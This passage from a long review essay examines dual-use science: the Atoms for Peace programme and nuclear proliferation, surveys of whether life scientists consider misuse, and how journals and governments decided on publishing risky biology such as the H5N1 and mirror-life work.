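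Many of the scientists at Geneva instead saw the programme as a chance to meet colleagues from the other side of the Iron Curtain. Vladimir Veksler, a leading Soviet physicist, called the conference unique in history. Krige shows that the same openness was useful for gathering intelligence. A physicist could share his results in good faith and still go home with useful information about a rival. A classified appendix to a 1950 report for the State Department had recommended learning about foreign research through friendly discussion at scientific meetings. Isidor Rabi, who helped plan the Geneva conference, had sat on the panel that wrote it.

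The Americans were alarmed by what they learned at the conference on the peaceful atom, and at least one of them began paying more attention to the atom's military uses. Frederick Seitz, a physicist at the University of Illinois, was so disturbed by Veksler's account of a powerful new accelerator that he urged the Defense Department to fund high-energy physics, pointing out that nuclear physicists had been good at developing weapons.

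### What officials knew about the risk

Drogan (2011), in *Atoms for Peace, US foreign policy and the globalization of nuclear technology*, argues that the Atoms for Peace agreements with other countries helped to quiet fears of nuclear weapons, encourage American business and strengthen alliances. She rejects the views that the programme was a genuine attempt at arms control or that it was mere propaganda. In a later conference paper, she wrote that the Atomic Energy Commission doubted that exporting power reactors was a good idea. Its staff recognised that nearly all the reactors that looked economically promising would produce material usable in bombs "in significant amounts", but they had to keep quiet about it in public. One member of the National Security Council warned that his colleagues would be choosing to export reactors "for psychological reasons alone".

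In 1954 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked his American counterpart, John Foster Dulles, why the United States was proposing to spread bomb-grade material all over the world. Dulles said he was sure it was not, but when he checked with his staff, he learned that Molotov was right. Dulles may have taken the word "peaceful" at face value, or perhaps nobody had explained to him how reactors work. The Commission's staff, however, had noticed the risk, and officials kept it out of public discussion because it would have spoiled the campaign.

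Some historians argue that Eisenhower's government gave due regard to proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, when it promoted the peaceful atom. They have a good case. Truman's policy of secrecy had already failed to prevent a Soviet bomb, and Eisenhower's officials introduced safeguards, which are rules and inspections meant to keep civilian material out of weapons. *Atoms for Peace* (Distillations magazine, 2014) points out that officials also turned down requests from countries they distrusted, and quotes the proliferation specialist Peter Lavoy, who sees the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty as a refined version of Eisenhower's policies. On this view, officials knowingly took a risk in return for influence and inspections.

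However, officials can know about a risk and still give it little weight. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements between pairs of countries and found that suppliers mostly acted for strategic reasons. He found very little evidence that concern about proliferation guided them. The 1957 American agreement with Iran fits this pattern. According to the Wilson Center's *Atomizing Iran*, it followed the Shah's request for help with economic and military development.

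### India's "peaceful nuclear explosion"

In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States sold India the heavy water for it. Heavy water slows neutrons down, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. The fuel in such a reactor gradually accumulates plutonium. India promised both suppliers that it would use what they provided only for peaceful purposes, but neither had arranged for inspections. American programmes also trained Indian nuclear scientists. India later extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel, and on 18 May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device under the desert, which the Indian government called a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

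India's description of its nuclear test as peaceful was more plausible at the time than it may sound now. The United States had spent years testing nuclear explosives for excavation and gas extraction, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India had not signed, offered its members the benefits of peaceful explosions. American and Canadian officials had told India before the test that they would not accept any nuclear explosion as a peaceful use, since a device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city. By then the reactor had been running for years under agreements that did not define "peaceful".

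Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days of India's 1974 nuclear test. The United States reacted mildly at first and continued to supply fuel for an Indian power station. Later in the decade the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their rules, and from 1978 the United States required its customers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, not just on American equipment. Homi Sethna, a chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, called the original cooperation agreement "the bedrock on which our nuclear program has been built".

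Pakistan's programme began in early 1972, more than two years before the Indian test, according to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017). The test therefore cannot have started the programme, though Distillations also says it drove Pakistan to commit itself to a nuclear arsenal.

The people involved seem to have remembered that reactors make plutonium. The strategy of competing with the Soviet Union for allies and influence best explains the decision to export reactors. Presenting nuclear technology as peaceful more plausibly explains why the export terms were so loose. Suppliers could accept a promise of peaceful use without asking what it excluded, and India could later call an explosion peaceful without admitting that it had broken the promise. This framing probably also helped keep the risk out of public debate, but in that case it was part of the strategy.

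### Did civilian cooperation spread the bomb?

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, to share nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. Countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of apparently harmless help, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor. These findings are consistent with officials having given proliferation too little weight.

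Miller instead looked at nuclear energy programmes, counting a country as having one if it had a power reactor in operation or under construction. For each country and year from 1954 to 2000, he recorded whether the country had an energy programme and whether it began pursuing weapons a year later. He then compared how weapons programmes fared in countries with and without an energy programme.

| Miller's comparison | With an energy programme | Without one |
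|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| American intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Years of pursuing weapons in which the country faced American sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

Rich industrial countries are better able to build both power stations and bombs, which may be why the first row seems to support Fuhrmann. Once Miller took account of wealth and industrial capacity, an energy programme raised the odds of seeking weapons by about 40%, which was far from statistically significant, while industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. When he counted only reactors already in operation, countries with an energy programme were slightly less likely than others to start seeking weapons.

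All of these percentages are based on about fifteen new weapons programmes, only four of them in countries with energy programmes. Miller concedes that such rare events make an effect hard to detect. He argues that a large but undetected effect should have produced large, uncertain estimates, whereas most of his were small and negative. This is a reasonable argument against a large effect, but he could easily have missed a moderate one.

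The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because Fuhrmann looked at civilian nuclear agreements and Miller looked at nuclear energy programmes. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Miller left out research reactors because he wanted to test energy programmes, and thought it would be nearly circular to show that countries with nuclear know-how are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. But the United States mainly offered research reactors under Atoms for Peace, and India's plutonium came from a research reactor. Fuhrmann's measure is therefore the better guide to the effects of Eisenhower's programme. However, a government already considering a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help, so some of the agreements may have resulted from an interest in weapons.

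Miller attributes the weak link between nuclear energy and weapons partly to the attention that civilian programmes attract. Other governments watch countries with power reactors and can cut off their fuel. Sweden started its energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a bomb. But its reactors came to depend on American heavy water, and using them for weapons would have violated the spirit of its agreement with Washington. At a 1977 meeting in Taiwan, most officials said they had to accept American demands because the United States controlled the island's nuclear fuel. Miller suggests that the old fear that civilian programmes would lead to bombs was partly a "self-defeating prophecy", because the people who held it worked to prevent that outcome.

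The same fear could also mislead intelligence analysts. In 1983 the CIA reported "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" in Iraq, and judged that Iraq could build a bomb by the 1990s only if a foreign supplier soon sold it a substantial reactor, preferably a power reactor. But Iraq had turned to enriching uranium after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, and it acquired the technology largely in secret. It was probably a few years from a rudimentary bomb when the Gulf War ended the programme. Miller attributes the CIA's mistake partly to its assumption that Iraq would seek a bomb through a civilian energy programme.

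## Do life scientists consider that their work could be misused?

Most of the life scientists questioned in studies rarely think about how their own work could be misused, although many say they should. Nuclear physicists after 1945 could hardly avoid the subject, because the whole world had seen what an atomic bomb could do. Biologists have had fewer reminders, and several studies suggest that many also have no training on misuse and little professional incentive to consider it.

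### Seminars in British universities

Dando and Rappert (2005), in *Codes of Conduct for the Life Sciences*, describe 25 seminars they held in university departments between October 2004 and May 2005, all but one in Britain. They had learned from earlier interviews that British life scientists knew little about dual use, so a questionnaire might have confused people or put them on the defensive. Instead, they used a slot in each department's weekly seminar series to show slides about contentious experiments. They asked the audience, usually fewer than forty people, whether scientists should have done the work and whether they should have published it.

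Every seminar covered an Australian experiment that had unexpectedly made the mousepox virus more dangerous. The experiment had alarmed arms-control experts, but Dando and Rappert write that it would be "extremely unusual" for more than 10% of an audience to have heard of it. Participants almost never mentioned the treaty that bans biological weapons, and few seemed to regard such weapons as a substantial threat. Nobody explained how research might contribute to the threat, even to refute the idea.

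Participants' most common argument against stopping an experiment was that somebody else would do it anyway. Many also said that results would get out whether or not a journal printed them, and that scientists had to publish to win funding. Dando and Rappert tried to counter the belief that research is inevitable by showing a slide on the rapid growth of American biodefence research, hoping someone would point out that governments choose which science to fund. Nobody did, and when they challenged the belief directly, the conversation tended to stop. Some participants defended publication by arguing that nobody could keep a method secret, while others said it was safe because methods are so hard to reproduce from a paper.

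Participants often thought the danger came from others. One thought people should worry less about "responsible institutions such as universities" than about countries that neither regulate their research nor publish it. Another complained that rules would only obstruct people who use science for good. This is what we would expect if researchers attribute misuse to outsiders. But there were exceptions, including a participant who called American biodefence spending "a terrible model" because it paid for experiments that led towards weapons.

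The seminars are better evidence of which things life scientists hadn't heard about than of what they believed. Participants were speaking in front of their colleagues to two visitors who set out to challenge their reasoning, and some may have used any argument that would protect their freedom to work. Dando and Rappert also never asked directly whether bioweapons were a threat, but inferred the answer from the discussion. These problems are much less likely to account for their finding that so few participants knew of the mousepox experiment.

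### American scientists who changed their research

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) found more concern in 2007, when it surveyed life scientists among its members jointly with the US National Research Council. According to the National Academies' *Results of the Survey*, 260 of the 1,744 life scientists who answered the question, or 15%, had changed how they did or shared their research because they worried that someone might use it for bioterrorism. The most common change, which 9% reported, was to say less about their research in conversation. About 4% had decided against a particular project, about 4% had decided against working with particular people, and 1% had decided not to submit a paper.

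Most members of the committee behind the survey had not expected so many American life scientists to have taken steps of this kind. In March 2008, 59 people at a biosecurity forum in Budapest guessed the number, and 43 said fewer than ten.

However, the survey's low response rate makes the 15% figure unreliable. The organisers invited 10,000 AAAS members and only 1,570 completed the questionnaire, though others answered part of it. Scientists who already cared about biosecurity were probably more likely to reply. A quarter of respondents said they had worked with pathogens or toxins on the government's control list, whereas the committee estimated that fewer than a tenth of American life scientists could legally be doing so at the time. Past work and confusion about the list may account for some of the difference. If no non-respondents had changed anything, the 260 scientists who said they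 had would make up 2.6% of those invited, so the true figure probably lies between 2.6% and 15%.

Respondents were more inclined to see a danger in biology as a whole than in their own laboratories. On average, they put the chance that dual-use research would help someone commit an act of bioterrorism within five years at 28%, though half of them put it at 10% or less. Only 16% of those doing research thought their own work was dual use. Another question listed seven kinds of experiment that a federal advisory board had said might need special review. Of the 82 scientists who said they were doing such experiments, 30% did not consider their research dual use. They may simply have disagreed with the board, which did not assume that every experiment on its list was dangerous.

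Scientists who regarded their work as dual use were over three times as likely to have changed it (38% against 11%). Recognising the risk may have led them to act, but someone who has dropped a project over fears of misuse is also likely to call her field dual use afterwards. Some changes, such as decisions not to collaborate, may have reflected prejudice rather than good judgement. A few respondents wrote hostile comments about foreign scientists, which disturbed the committee, and one called foreign students and researchers the largest threat.

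### What researchers do and what they expect of others

In *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) judged life scientists by a standard the scientists set themselves. In January and February 2022, they surveyed people at a prestigious American university who directly manipulate DNA or RNA. They invited 347 people and received 183 responses. They discarded 56 because the respondent had rushed or failed an attention check, which left 127.

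To keep the questionnaire short, Greene and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of four branches. Thirty-five people answered questions about laboratory accidents, 37 answered the same questions about deliberate misuse of their laboratory's biological materials, and 33 answered them about "information release", which means sharing results that someone then uses to cause harm. The remaining 22 received different questions, including which targets of harm they had ever considered. Most of those who answered had considered harm to the public, but far fewer had considered harm to crops, livestock or wildlife.

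People in the first three branches reported how often they considered the risk in their own laboratory, from "never or almost never" to "daily", and how often a typical scientist in their research community should consider it. Greene and colleagues then counted those who considered it at least as often as they thought a typical scientist should.

| Risk | Faculty who met their own standard | Postdocs, students and staff who met their own standard |
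|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accidents | 3 of 6 | 4 of 19 |
| Deliberate misuse | 1 of 7 | 1 of 24 |
| Information release | 4 of 6 | 4 of 22 |

Most of the non-faculty respondents said that they never or almost never considered deliberate misuse or information release. Only six or seven professors answered about each risk, too few to support any conclusion about faculty. The non-faculty result on deliberate misuse is more reliable, though it comes from a single university. If a quarter of such researchers met their own standard, a random sample of 24 would have less than a 1% chance of including one or none who did.

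The paper also reports that people were more likely to meet their standard on accidents than on either of the other risks. The counts support this for deliberate misuse but not for information release, where 8 of 28 people met their standard, compared with 7 of 25 for accidents. Respondents thought about accidents more often, but they presumably also expected a typical scientist to think about them more often.

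Almost all of these researchers worked at the lower biosafety levels, and 71 of the 91 who answered said that their laboratory could do little or no harm even if they were careless, so perhaps they had little reason to think about misuse. But they had set the standard for a typical scientist in their own research community, whose work is presumably no more dangerous than theirs. They may instead have named a high standard because it sounded responsible. Still, 82% of those in the deliberate-misuse branch at least slightly agreed that they had an unofficial responsibility to consider misuse.

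### Knowing about misuse in general

In *Life scientists' views and perspectives on the regulation of dual-use research*, Engel-Glatter and Ienca report interviews with 19 microbiologists, virologists and cell biologists in Switzerland between October 2012 and February 2013, soon after a debate about the possible misuse of bird flu experiments had reached the newspapers. All of them knew about the debate, but almost none had considered that their own research could be misused. They explained that their pathogens were fairly harmless or did not infect humans, or that they studied how pathogens behave without deliberately altering them.

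These were reasonable answers, since none of their projects met the official American definition of worrying research. But one of them realised during the interview that the work did have dual-use potential, which suggests that others might have found such potential in theirs if they had looked. Most of the group favoured some form of regulation, usually by scientific institutions, though they worried about bureaucracy.

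Scientists' attention to misuse seems to depend more on whether they work with something dangerous than on dangers they hear about in the news. For *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (Oeschger and Jenal, 2018), the Swiss Academy of Sciences brought together 46 scientists from across the life sciences. Those who handled dangerous pathogens, and some synthetic biologists, said that they already considered security when planning research. One participant had turned down an international collaboration because of the risk of misuse. Participants thought that awareness in other fields was low, even among biosafety officers. If believing that their work saves lives were the main obstacle to noticing misuse, influenza virologists should be among the least attentive, since they have at least as much reason to believe it as plant biologists do.

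The Academy had hoped to write a code of conduct on misuse, but most participants doubted that it would be useful, and many disliked the restrictive, negative tone of existing codes. Some suggested a one-sentence commitment to the good of society instead, similar to the Hippocratic Oath. Scientists could sign such a sentence sincerely without asking who might misuse their results. But almost all participants supported open discussion and efforts to raise awareness, and the Academy published a brochure on misuse in place of the code.

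The drug designers who adapted their toxicity software to generate probable poisons had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins without considering misuse. They had vaguely known of security concerns about pathogens and toxic chemicals, but thought these did not apply to people who work on computers. They called themselves naive, and King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) quotes their explanation that they had spent decades using AI "to improve human health--not to degrade it".

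This is unusually direct testimony that good intentions kept scientists from noticing how their work could be misused. But they gave this explanation afterwards, and people are often poor judges of why something did not occur to them. The researchers also said that nobody had trained them to consider misuse and that machine-learning research did not require it. Their recommendations include ethics training for students, discussion at scientific conferences, controlled access to models and a hotline for reporting suspicious work, none of which requires scientists to think less of their field.

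### When scientists advertise the danger

Filippa Lentzos, a security scholar at King's College London who co-wrote the drug designers' paper, had earlier argued that people worried about the wrong kinds of misuse. In *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014) examine synthetic biology, a field whose leading figures promised to make biology easier to engineer. The three had spent years attending meetings of synthetic biologists and biosecurity experts, and had held a workshop for both groups.

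From the field's early days, leading synthetic biologists talked freely about its dangers. In a report meant to attract government funding, Drew Endy, one of the field's best-known advocates, wrote that biological technology posed "a danger on par with any past experience". Marris and colleagues argue that such warnings emphasised the technology's power, which helped to attract money and political support. The warnings also made the scientists look thoughtful and let them present their field as a defence against the threat. That the technology's keenest promoters talked this way suggests that liking a technology doesn't always make people see it as safe.

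Marris and colleagues took the term "uncomfortable knowledge" from the social scientist Steve Rayner. It means knowledge that an institution ignores or plays down, not always consciously, because accepting it would make the institution's goals harder to pursue. They identify three examples in synthetic biology:

- Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot get from a paper.
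- Making a weapon takes far more than a scientific result, including specialised teams and organisation that even state programmes struggled to provide.
- Whether research is dangerous depends on who uses it and in what setting, so nobody can reliably sort it into safe and dangerous pieces.

All three make an attack by amateurs less likely, which ought to be reassuring. But they also cast doubt on some of the work of organisations that exist to manage the threat, and the first two cast doubt on the promise that engineering will make biology easy. At the workshop, some synthetic biologists first said that engineering would remove the need for difficult craft skills. When the security experts became alarmed, others replied that few people could build an aeroplane, even though its parts are well understood.

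Marris and colleagues conclude that fears of misuse were exaggerated and, more importantly, misplaced. Discussions kept returning to terrorists and amateur "biohackers", although American investigators had attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to Bruce Ivins, a biologist working for the Defense Department. Marris and colleagues seldom heard synthetic biologists raise concerns about military funding, even though DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent $35 million on one synthetic biology programme between 2012 and 2014 and planned to spend another $115 million by 2018. Some scientists defended military funding by pointing to greener explosives and sensors for detecting mines. These scientists may have approved of the military uses or been reluctant to criticise a sponsor.

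Almost any behaviour fits the argument, which weakens it. On this account, scientists are protecting their field whether they play misuse down or play it up. The neglected knowledge also comes from the authors' own discipline, the social study of science, and their view of how much practical skill an attacker would need dates from 2014. They are persuasive on the narrower point that a field can talk constantly about misuse and still pay little attention to its own members and funders.

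### Self-image, training or career pressure

Greene and colleagues' survey allows a rough comparison of the possible causes. They assigned people to the survey's branches at random, so the groups should have had about equally favorable views of their field. A generally favorable view of biology should have reduced concern about accidents as well as misuse, but people gave more thought to accidents than to misuse.

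Career pressure does not explain why respondents did worst on misuse either. They rated how such pressure affects whether scientists consider each risk, on a seven-point scale from discouraging to encouraging, and the averages were all close to 3, on the discouraging side. Only seven people thought that career pressures encouraged scientists to consider any of the risks. These pressures may well explain why respondents fell short of their own standards on all three risks, and the British scientists who talked about publishing to win funding described the same pressures.

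Training differed much more. About 70% of respondents had received formal instruction on accidents, 13% on deliberate misuse, and 7% on information release. In the Swiss interviews, all 19 scientists had thought about biosafety, which Engel-Glatter and Ienca partly attribute to strict Swiss rules, but none had received training on dual use.

Lack of training is therefore the best-supported explanation, but it is not proven. Training on accidents comes with inspections and legal duties, and most laboratories have had spills but very few have encountered a terrorist, so training may not be the only reason scientists pay more attention to accidents. People had the least training on information release but met their own standard on it about as often as on accidents, which also fits the explanation badly. None of these studies trained one group of scientists and compared it with an untrained group,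 and some of the Swiss interviewees doubted that ethics courses would change anyone's behaviour.

Scientists' belief that their field does good could still matter indirectly. A university that takes the benefits of its research for granted may see no reason to teach students about misuse. The same belief can make scientists resist measures against misuse. One of Greene and colleagues' respondents feared that bureaucracy would smother "the ethos of science that has been so beneficial for humanity". In the British seminars, the worry that a national review system would delay harmless research came up more than ten times. Scientists who raise these objections may have noticed the possibility of misuse and decided that controls would hinder research too much.

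None of these studies compared how strongly each scientist believed that her field does good with how often she considered misuse. For *Ethical Relationships Between Science and Society*, Small (2011) surveyed 733 scientists at New Zealand research institutes and developed measures of their optimism about technology and their awareness of moral issues. Researchers could ask biologists such questions along with those Greene and colleagues asked about respondents' own laboratories.

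Scientists' good opinion of their work may also make them more willing to deal with misuse. Dando and Rappert expected people who see their research as benefiting humankind to respond carefully if they came to see greater dangers in it. Marris and colleagues cite interviews in which Caitriona McLeish and Paul Nightingale found British scientists far more willing to help with biosecurity when others treated them as "guardians" rather than "naïve dupes".

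## How do biology and AI decide what is too dangerous to publish?

In biology, authors and journal editors mostly decide whether to publish, and they have nearly always chosen to do so. In AI, the decision has passed from individual researchers to a few companies, which withhold far more, often for commercial reasons as well as for safety. Neither field has an agreed way to weigh a publication's possible harm against its benefits.

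### What the Asilomar meeting left out

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium. Some biologists suspected that the virus could cause cancer in people, and one of them telephoned Berg to object. In *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, Cobb (2025) describes how Berg at first dismissed the objection, but talked it over with colleagues and dropped the experiment a few months later. That year he also presented his plans at a summer school in Sicily, where about eighty people argued until midnight over whether anyone should do such work. According to a 1978 book by John Lear, Berg would have preferred to discuss health hazards instead.

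In July 1974 Berg and other leading molecular biologists published a letter asking colleagues to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says everyone observed it. About 150 scientists then met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to work out how the research could safely resume. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by ruling out any discussion of biological weapons. He said the issue was very serious and called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare", but said the meeting was not designed to deal with the issue.

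On the eve of the meeting, one of its working groups, whose members included a campaigner against biological weapons, proposed a statement that the greatest hazard might come from military applications and that governments should ban these by treaty. The organisers left this out of the declaration they put to the vote. Asked why, Baltimore said that participants were split, and that several had argued at length that this was a philosophical question about the right to free inquiry. Berg offered a compromise that did not mention weapons, saying only that scientists should not do some experiments at all with the containment then available. It passed with few dissenters.

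The organisers had clearly noticed the military danger, so their good opinion of molecular biology had not kept them from seeing it. They left it out because raising it threatened an agreement they badly wanted, and because some of their colleagues regarded any ban as an attack on scientific freedom. They may also have thought that weapons were a matter for governments. But Baltimore seems not to have known that governments had already acted. Soon after Asilomar he said that a treaty on biological warfare would be a good idea, and an arms-control official phoned to tell him that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already covered new weapons. By then the Soviet Union had begun a secret weapons programme using recombinant DNA, and a sentence from Asilomar would probably not have stopped it.

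The Asilomar meeting led to American guidelines on containment, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) still requires its grant-holders to follow. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy covering all biohazards, but this too is a biosafety policy. Microbiologists tend to remember Asilomar fondly. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) celebrates the meeting and the Biological Weapons Convention together as evidence that "humanity can act responsibly". It does not mention that Asilomar's organisers had kept biological weapons off the agenda.

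### The journal editors' statement of 2003

Journal editors took up the problem of misuse after the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. Rappert (2007) recounts in *The Dilemmas of Dual-use Research* that George Poste, who chaired a Pentagon task force on bioterrorism, said biology must "lose its innocence" or face draconian laws. After a 2002 paper in *Science* reported making poliovirus from scratch, eight members of Congress proposed a resolution about the dangers of publishing such work.

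In January 2003 a group of editors, scientists and officials met in Washington and drafted the *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003). It opens with the good that research papers have done, from protecting public health to "enhancing global stability and security", and then acknowledges that new science may sometimes do harm. It says that if an editor concludes that the potential harm of publication outweighs the benefit to society, the authors should change the paper or the journal should not publish it. The signatories could not say how an editor would reach that conclusion, and they admitted that they could not yet list or define the information they had in mind.

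The statement was largely a response to outside pressure. Hagmann reports in *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research* that government officials had encouraged scientists to draw up their own scheme. Eckard Wimmer, who had led the poliovirus work and signed the statement, said scientists had been warned that the government might otherwise "put the screws on". Some scientists still objected. Stanley Falkow, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that after fifty years of studying the subject he could not tell which papers would do more harm than good, and he did not see how editors could.

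The signatories were mainly worried about terrorists. They did not discuss what governments might do with published research, and some of them were officials from the White House science office and the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. This omission fits the tendency to attribute misuse to outsiders, although governments also depend less on published papers because they can commission the research they want.

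### Why reviewers found so little to worry about

In *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, Rappert (2014) collected what publishers and funders had disclosed about their reviews. The first row of this table comes from Hagmann, and the other rows come from Rappert.

| Reviewer | Work reviewed | Flagged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology, 2001–2002 | 14,000 manuscripts | 2 | Published with minor changes |
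| American Society for Microbiology, after the 2003 statement | 16,000 manuscripts | 3 | Sent for extra security review |
| Nature Publishing Group, 2005–2008 | 74,000 biology submissions | 28 | None rejected for this reason |
| NIH, early 2012 | 785 projects on dangerous pathogens or toxins | 10 | Labelled "of concern" |

Rappert found no civilian review since 2003 whose final judgement was that the risks of a piece of research outweighed its benefits. He thought this remarkable because the American government had spent billions of dollars on biodefence research since 2001, which should have produced more of the work that causes concern.

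A large part of his explanation is the presumption of benefit. To show that a paper is dangerous, an editor has to estimate the chance that an unknown person will someday use it to make an unspecified weapon, and how much damage the weapon would do despite countermeasures. Nobody has to show with similar care that the paper will make anyone healthier. Evidence of danger can even count in a paper's favour, because people preparing defences want to know about it. Nicholas Cozzarelli, who edited the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), told Hagmann that any work of value to terrorists would also help to counter them. An editor who believes this will rarely find a reason to reject a paper as too dangerous.

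Rappert also gives reasons that have little to do with a good opinion of science. Reviewers judge one paper at a time, and most papers add only a little to published work. Few editors know much about weapons, and few life scientists consider that their own work could be misused.

A simpler explanation is that very little of the submitted work was dangerous. Holtcamp (2012), in *One Study, Two Paths*, describes two studies that help test this. Megan Morgan and colleagues reviewed 734 research registrations at NIH and flagged 1.6% as possibly "of concern", but after a closer look decided that nobody could readily use any of that work to harm the public. Molly Stitt-Fischer and colleagues screened 3,444 NIH progress summaries and flagged 2.9% as having dual-use potential. At that rate, Nature's publisher would have flagged about 2,100 of its 74,000 submissions instead of 28. The comparison is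 rough, since NIH projects differ from manuscripts and the screeners may have used a broader definition.

Low danger is therefore a good explanation for why journals rejected almost nothing, but a weaker one for why they flagged so little. Scientists may also have withheld some of the most worrying work, as a few respondents to the American survey of life scientists said they had. Many journals were also not checking for dangerous research. When David Resnik and colleagues surveyed 400 life-science journals, only 7.7% of the 155 that replied had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts. One editor appeared to misunderstand the term, taking a "dual use" policy to mean using two methods of peer review.

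Most manuscripts pose little danger, which could explain why journals publish them. The few that alarmed well-informed people are a better test of the presumption of benefit. In 2005 the US health department asked PNAS not to publish an analysis of how terrorists could poison the milk supply. The journal published it anyway, with an editorial arguing that open inquiry makes the public safer. According to *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, journals also eventually published the disputed papers on the 1918 flu virus, bird flu and the synthesis of horsepox virus.

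American rules also pushed editors towards publication. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that under a 1985 presidential directive, fundamental research was either classified or free to publish. Editors could still refuse a paper, but they had no official way to publish part of it and pass the rest to people who needed it.

The editors may have been right to publish. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites evidence that people systematically overestimate the harms of research and underestimate its benefits. Withholding information can also backfire. In 2013, researchers who believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin with no effective treatment left its genetic sequence out of their papers. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* suggests that the omission may have increased the risk. Later tests by other scientists found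 that an existing antitoxin worked.

### The bird flu papers

The disclosed reviews contain no dispute like the one over H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, showed that an altered version could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for people.

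NIH had funded both projects without resolving whether anyone might misuse the results. Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who sat on the government's biosecurity advisory board, argues in *H5N1* that NIH should have resolved this at the start, because the work clearly fell into categories that the National Academies had already singled out for scrutiny. By the autumn of 2011, the teams had submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. According to Ehrlich, White House security staff saw the manuscripts and raised concerns. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* instead reports that the journals' editors asked for the board's opinion.

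In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the main findings without the details someone would need to repeat the experiments. The journals agreed, although they had no legal duty to. *Science* made its agreement conditional on a written government plan for getting the missing details to scientists who needed them.

In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in this kind of research. They defended the work as safe and important, and said they were pausing because of the intense public debate (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). They eventually extended the pause to a year. In February 2012, a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication.

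The American board met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's in full, and voted twelve to six for Fouchier's. The board said that new information had made the work look less dangerous and more useful. One of its members, Ken Berns, gave Holtcamp the more practical reason that there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and no agency willing to take on the job. Another member complained in a leaked letter that the board had been biased towards finding a way "to get us out of this difficult situation". Both journals published the papers within three months.

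The board began by asking whether the benefits justified the risks, and by the end it was also asking whether withholding was feasible. The same people had voted unanimously the other way three months earlier, so a stronger belief that virology does good can't explain the reversal.

The dispute did lead the US government to require researchers to establish the benefits of a narrow class of experiments before it would fund them. From February 2013, the health department would fund work that made H5N1 more transmissible only if the work addressed a question of high significance to public health and no safer method could answer it. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) observe in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* that attention then shifted from misuse to accidents. After safety lapses at federal laboratories in 2014, the government began a three-year pause in funding for some work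 on flu and coronaviruses.

In 2026 the White House went further and barred federal funding for seven kinds of pathogen research. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that an independent committee will take over reviews from the funding agencies, and that anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. It quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing advocate of stricter oversight, who thinks the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict. About half of the 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Scientists had not settled the question of risk in two decades, and they now had less say in it.

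### Mirror life

*Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in December 2024 by Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists, argued that no one should create mirror bacteria. These bacteria, which nobody had yet made, would consist of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. They might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell herself.

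The group said that nobody should make mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This reverses the presumption of benefit, because anyone who wants to go ahead must prove that the work is safe. No attack had prompted the call, and no government was threatening to regulate the subject. Several members of the group had spent their careers in synthetic biology and showed no sign of having lost faith in it.

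But the mirror-life researchers had less to give up by stopping than the flu researchers did. A mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away, few careers depended on it, and the group exempted mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines. Fouchier and Kawaoka had already finished their experiments and written them up. The danger of mirror life also comes largely from accidental escape, which biologists have been more willing to discuss than misuse since Asilomar. Under its 2026 policy, the American government will not fund mirror-life research, though Huxiu reports that scientists disagree about whether to ban it at this stage.

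### Openness and GPT-2

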